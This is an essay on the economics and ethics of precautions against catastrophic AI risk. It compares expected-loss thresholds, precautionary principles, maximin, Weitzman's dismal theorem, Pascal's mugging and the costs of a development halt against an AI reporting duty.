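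A precaution is worth taking if the expected loss it prevents is greater than its cost. Let p be the probability of the disaster, L the loss it would cause, C the cost of the precaution, and e the fraction of p that the precaution removes. The expected loss prevented is p × e × L, so the precaution is worth taking if p is greater than C / (e × L).

Suppose a safety rule for AI agents would cost $2 billion and remove a tenth of the chance of a disaster before the end of 2030. The government values preventing one death at $10 million.

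| Deaths in the disaster | Loss | Probability above which the rule pays |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | $500 million | None |
| 1 million | $10 trillion | 1 in 500 |
| 830 million (a tenth of humanity) | $8.3 quadrillion | 1 in 415,000 |
| 8.3 billion (extinction) | $83 quadrillion | 1 in 4.15 million |

The rule isn't worth its cost for the smallest disaster, because even if a $500 million loss were certain, the rule would save only a tenth of it, or $50 million. For a disaster that killed a million people, the rule is worth its cost at any probability above 0.2%. A minister who puts the chance of that disaster at 1% and a colleague who puts it at 20% can therefore both vote for the rule without settling their disagreement.

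The threshold still depends on how well the rule works, which may be as hard to estimate as the probability of the disaster. If the rule removed only 1/10,000 of that probability, it would not be worth its cost for a disaster that killed a million people, however probable the disaster was, and the threshold for one that killed a tenth of humanity would rise to about 1 in 415. The largest losses in the table also exceed the value of everything people own. They come from extending the price people put on small risks to human extinction, and nobody knows whether that is legitimate.

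In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Price (2023) argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He borrows an example from Heather Douglas. Emergency rooms treat many healthy people as possible heart attack patients because missing a real one is much worse. Criminal courts let some guilty people go because convicting an innocent person is worse. In both places, the harm a mistake would do determines how much evidence people need before they act.

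Price also suggests a safety standard for AI that could threaten the human species. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights, and he treats this rate as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk. But he doesn't say what corresponds to a flight. A 1 in 10 million chance of extinction over the whole future of AI would be very safe, but if each task an agent did carried that risk, everyone would probably be dead within days.

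Regulators can sometimes decide when they know only the range of possible outcomes. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, imagines a rule that costs $100 million and brings benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion. The rule is worth adopting because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost. This method fails if both the harms and the benefits of a technology could be anything from zero to enormous and nobody can assign probabilities to them. Economists call this lack of probabilities Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who described it in 1921. Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, gives runaway AI as an example of a danger whose likelihood is difficult or impossible to quantify because nothing like it has happened.

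### Precautionary principles

A precautionary principle is a rule for acting before the evidence is complete. The version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, applies to threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage. It holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is not a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures". This demand is modest because a measure must still be worth its cost.

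Stronger versions of the precautionary principle put the burden of proof on anyone who creates a potential risk and require regulation even if nobody can show that significant harm is likely. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that such a rule forbids every option, because regulation and inaction both create risks. A ban on AI in hospitals, for example, would protect patients from the software's mistakes but expose them to doctors' mistakes that the software would have caught.

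Sunstein, best known in this debate for his work on probability neglect, also defends special precautions against the worst cases. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein 2006) gives three grounds for them. People sometimes underestimate the expected loss from a true catastrophe. Politicians may delay without good reason, because the costs come now and the benefits come in the distant future. And regulators may face uncertainty that they can't reduce to probabilities. The first two grounds are claims about people's mistakes, so precautions would correct for a known bias toward doing too little.

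*Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) recommends buying an "option" against harms that nobody can undo. Regulators who don't yet know how large or likely such a harm is would pay to keep the ability to prevent it later. For example, a government might pay for reliable ways to shut down large data centers before anyone knows whether a shutdown will be necessary.

### Choosing the least bad worst case

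People who follow the maximin rule choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein (2024) uses an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in which option A brings either $100 or a bullet, and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone following maximin would choose B. If people knew that A had only a 1 in 10 million chance of the bullet and that B almost certainly meant the slap, many would choose A. Maximin doesn't take these probabilities into account, so it makes sense only if people don't know them.

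John Rawls, who used the rule in his theory of justice, thought it suited only special circumstances. The case for it is strongest if all three of these conditions hold:

- Nobody can assign reliable probabilities to the outcomes.
- The people choosing care very little about anything they might gain beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options have possible outcomes that they could hardly accept.

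Gardiner adds that the threat has to be realistic, which stops people from using the rule against any disaster they can invent.

People could hardly accept extinction, and the available estimates of its probability are unreliable. But many people care a great deal about what they might gain from AI. A patient with an incurable disease, for example, would not agree that life with today's medicine is good enough to make further progress unimportant.

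Maximin also gives no guidance if every option has an equally bad worst case. Suppose advanced AI might cause human extinction, but might also stop a pandemic that would otherwise cause it. Extinction is then the worst case whether or not AI is banned. To choose between the two options, people have to judge which route to extinction is more likely, but maximin is meant for making choices without such judgments.

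Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls the maximin rule a terrible idea for regulation in general but attractive under a few conditions. One is that the worst cases are very bad and not improbable. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis might then support the same precautions.

### Weitzman and the extremes

*On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) shows that very unlikely outcomes can decide a cost-benefit calculation. Weitzman's argument starts from the premise that ordinary events provide little information about extreme ones.

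Suppose the yearly high-water mark of a river follows a bell curve, and engineers calculate a 1 in 32,000 chance of a flood four standard deviations above the average. They estimated the standard deviation, a measure of how much the level varies, from a short record, and there is a 10% chance that the true figure is twice their estimate. If it is, the same flood is only two standard deviations above the average and has a chance of about 1 in 44. Taking both possibilities into account, the flood's probability is about 1 in 430, over 70 times what the engineers calculated, even though their forecast for a typical year hardly changes.

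A distribution has a fat tail if the probability of extreme events falls slowly as the events get larger. Suppose disasters ten times as large are one-fifth as likely. Each larger class of disaster then adds twice as much expected loss as the one before, so the total depends mainly on the largest disaster the analyst includes. If disasters ten times as large are one-twentieth as likely, each class adds half as much as the one before, and the analyst can safely ignore the largest disasters.

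Weitzman's "dismal theorem" is a more formal result about how much a society should give up today for one extra guaranteed unit of consumption in the future. If the damage has no known limit, that amount grows without bound as the society places more value on its own survival. More data can't remove the problem entirely, because any finite record contains too little information about extreme outcomes.

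Weitzman gives an easier example, in which q is the probability of a catastrophe that ends life and λ measures how highly people value avoiding it. For a single person's life, λ is very roughly 100 times yearly consumption. Weitzman tries 1,000 for civilization. Under his other assumptions, people should be willing to give up a share qλ / (1 + qλ) of their consumption to remove the danger. If q is 0.5% and λ is 1,000, that share is 83%.

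The formula depends only on the product of q and λ. The share falls to 33% if λ is 100, or if λ stays at 1,000 but the probability is 0.05%. A tenfold error in the value of civilization therefore matters as much as a tenfold error in the probability. Weitzman's case for paying attention to the extremes is strong, but the 83% is too sensitive to these inputs to use as a budget.

Other economists doubted that the theorem applies widely. Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, agreed that the choice of probability distribution matters but found that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which do not cover many kinds of uncertainty. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the simple ideas behind his approach than to the technicalities.

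He had included "runaway computer systems" in a list of about half a dozen disasters comparable to extreme climate change. He thought climate change was the most worrying, though he admitted that this might be little more than intuition. He was less worried about asteroids, because astronomers know roughly how often large ones hit the Earth, and about genetically modified crops, because nature has already tried countless genetic combinations. AI has neither a long record nor a comparable natural experiment, so by his reasoning it probably belongs closer to climate change than to asteroids. In 2009 he had much less reason to think about AI than people do now.

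### When the calculation itself may be wrong

A very small probability often comes from a calculation, and the calculation may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a report which puts a catastrophe at 1 in a billion has really given the probability *if its argument is sound*. Let X be the catastrophe and A the argument's being sound. Then

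P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The total probability of catastrophe is then 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001, or just over 1 in a million. That is about 1,000 times the report's figure of 1 in a billion, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

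A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. In hospitals, where people have every reason to be careful, about 1% to 2% of drug doses are wrong. Physicists can also get the most dangerous experiments wrong. In 1954 they expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. The bomb yielded 15 megatons, and its fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

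Their main example is the fear that particle colliders could destroy the Earth. A safety analysis for a collider at Brookhaven, New York, used about 30 steps of reasoning to put one such risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, which is more than a million times the calculated risk. The analysis did contain a flaw, because it treated the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, although nobody would be alive to observe the Earth's destruction. The collider had run for five years before anyone corrected this. The corrected estimate was below 1 in a trillion per year, so finding a flaw doesn't always mean the danger was greater than people thought.

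*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 10⁻⁴⁰. Physicists can reasonably conclude from such a figure that their theory rules out the disaster, but they can't be that sure the theory is correct.

Ord and colleagues combine this point with the expected-loss threshold. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the collider, and the disaster would kill all 6.5 billion people then alive, its probability has to be below about 1 in 6.5 million. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the safety argument is flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw has to be below 0.15%. They argue that nobody had given a good reason to think it was below 0.15%, without claiming that it was higher.

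The correction matters much less for AI, because most published estimates are percentages, not billionths, and the same possible flaw would barely change an estimate of 1%. It matters more when someone multiplies the probabilities of overcoming a long list of obstacles and concludes that catastrophe has a 1 in 10 million chance. If there is a 1% chance that the list leaves out an important route to catastrophe, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe in that case, the overall probability is about 1 in 100,000.

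Extremely high estimates should also be adjusted for the chance that the argument behind them is wrong. Roman Yampolskiy has put the probability of "doom" at 99.99%. Someone who found his argument convincing but allowed a 10% chance that it was flawed, and a 20% chance of doom if it was, should estimate about 92%.

The possibility of a mistake in the calculation can therefore raise the estimated probability of a catastrophe, but the severity of the catastrophe does not. The formula would work the same way if X were a harmless blue flash in the collider. Severity only makes the correction worth the trouble, since few people need to know whether the chance of a blue flash is 1 in a billion or 1 in a million.

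### Pascal's mugging

If a large enough loss can outweigh any small probability, anyone can win an argument by inventing a larger loss. Eliezer Yudkowsky named this problem Pascal's mugging in 2007. An unarmed stranger threatens to use magic to kill a quadrillion people in another universe unless you give him your wallet. If you think there is a 1 in a trillion chance that he will do this, the expected loss is 1,000 lives, so you should apparently hand over the wallet. If you lower the probability, he can raise the number of victims.

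Price accepts that this is a reasonable objection to his principle, but answers that people have to rely on the expertise of those who raise a concern, and that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". This is a good reply to anyone who dismisses AI risk as a Pascal's mugging. But it makes the case for precautions depend on those probabilities, which are mostly personal judgments. If better evidence showed that the chance of extinction was 1 in a trillion, Price could no longer give this reply.

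Ord and colleagues faced a similar complaint, that their reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil because nobody can prove that it won't destroy the world. They answer that there is no plausible mechanism, so holding on to the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, and the expected losses balance out. The same reasoning partly answers the mugging, since a magician who likes to punish greed might kill the same number of people if you do pay. AI is different because people have described ways it could cause a catastrophe, and researchers can test some of the early steps. People have also described ways AI could prevent a catastrophe, but the two possibilities need not be equally likely.

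An analyst could instead reject the mugger's demand by capping the loss or ignoring all probabilities below, say, 1 in a billion. Weitzman objected to such cutoffs because the result can depend on where the analyst happens to set them. He also worried that his theorem would "freeze all progress" if people took it too literally, and he thought they would have to decide case by case how much weight to give it. That means judging how plausible each disaster is, as Gardiner's requirement of a realistic threat also does. People therefore still need some judgment of probability when they don't have an exact one.

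### What precautions cost

RAND's Michael Vermeer opposes halting AI development as a precaution. In Scientific American, he argues that shutting AI down makes sense only if people don't care much about its benefits. Since they do care, he thinks they shouldn't give up those benefits to avoid a "highly uncertain" catastrophe, even if that catastrophe is extinction.

Vermeer is right that the benefits count. Suppose a ten-year halt would delay medical advances that save a million lives a year, leading to 10 million deaths. To save as many lives in expectation, the halt would have to lower the chance of extinction by about 0.12 percentage points. Someone who thinks it would lower that chance by a full percentage point would expect it to save 83 million lives, and could support it while caring a great deal about the benefits. Vermeer's "only if" is therefore too strong. Calling the catastrophe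 highly uncertain doesn't settle the matter either, because a halt could lower an uncertain probability by much more or much less than 0.12 points.

Supporters of a halt can add that extinction would permanently end all the benefits of AI, while a halt would only delay most of them. Vermeer's defenders can reply that a halt might not lower the risk much, because some developers could continue in secret and the world would lose whatever help AI might have given against pandemics and other dangers. The calculation depends on the *net* change in risk, and people can dispute even whether a halt would raise or lower it.

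Price holds that people who want to set aside concerns about existential risk from AI face a very high burden of proof. This is a persuasive argument for studying the risk, since an unnecessary study wastes only some money and time. It is a less persuasive argument for halting AI, because halting it over a false alarm could lead to millions of deaths. The emergency room that Price describes can admit healthy people freely because an extra test does them little harm, but it doesn't operate on everyone with chest pain.

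Vermeer recommends measures that would be useful even if AI never threatened to kill everyone. Governments could reduce the number of nuclear weapons, restrict the most powerful greenhouse gases and watch more closely for pandemics. He also supports research on AI safety, because the same methods would reduce lesser harms that are more certain to occur. Such measures can be justified without any minimum probability of extinction, since their other benefits alone may be worth the cost.

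### Cheap measures and costly ones

A doctor is right to admit a patient with a 2% chance of a heart attack because a heart attack can be fatal, but that danger doesn't raise the chance above 2%. Arguments about AI should also separate how severe a disaster would be from how likely it is. Severity can justify adopting a measure at a lower probability, but it doesn't make the disaster more likely. If anything, a disaster that everyone recognizes as terrible may become less likely because people take more care to prevent it.

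The probability needed to justify acting also depends on the measure. The figures below are invented and concern a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, with each death again valued at $10 million.

| | Duty to record agents' actions and report serious breaches | Worldwide ban on building more capable AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per year | $500 million | $5 trillion |
| Share of the yearly risk removed | 1% | 50% |
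| Yearly probability above which it pays | 1 in 166,000 | 1 in 830 (0.12%) |

The reporting duty needs a probability only 1/200 as high as the ban does. For a disaster of this size, the forecasts of the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel work out to roughly 0.04% a year with slow AI progress and 0.2% with rapid progress, if the risk up to 2050 is spread evenly. Either figure would easily justify the reporting duty, but only the higher one would justify the ban.

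The case for the ban also depends more on how well it would work. If secret projects continued and the ban removed only a twentieth of the risk, the yearly probability of catastrophe would have to be at least 1.2% to justify it. If the ban left development to the least careful groups and increased the risk, no probability could justify it, and a more severe catastrophe would strengthen the case against it. A reporting duty could fail too, but it is hard to see how it would make a catastrophe much more likely.

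A legislature that repealed the reporting duty after two years would have lost about $1 billion. It could also lift the ban, but that wouldn't bring back people who had died waiting for a treatment. Delaying action can be irreversible too, if developers lose control of a system in the meantime. Weitzman described the same difficulty in climate policy, where both the accumulated gases and the money spent on avoiding them may turn out to be expensive mistakes that nobody can undo. Irreversibility alone therefore doesn't determine which mistake to avoid.

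Governments can make a costly measure easier to reverse by giving it an end date. A six-month pause that lapses unless legislators renew it would cost about $2.5 trillion on the figures above, so it would still need far better evidence than the reporting duty does. But companies would report breaches during the pause, and legislators could use those reports to decide whether to renew it.
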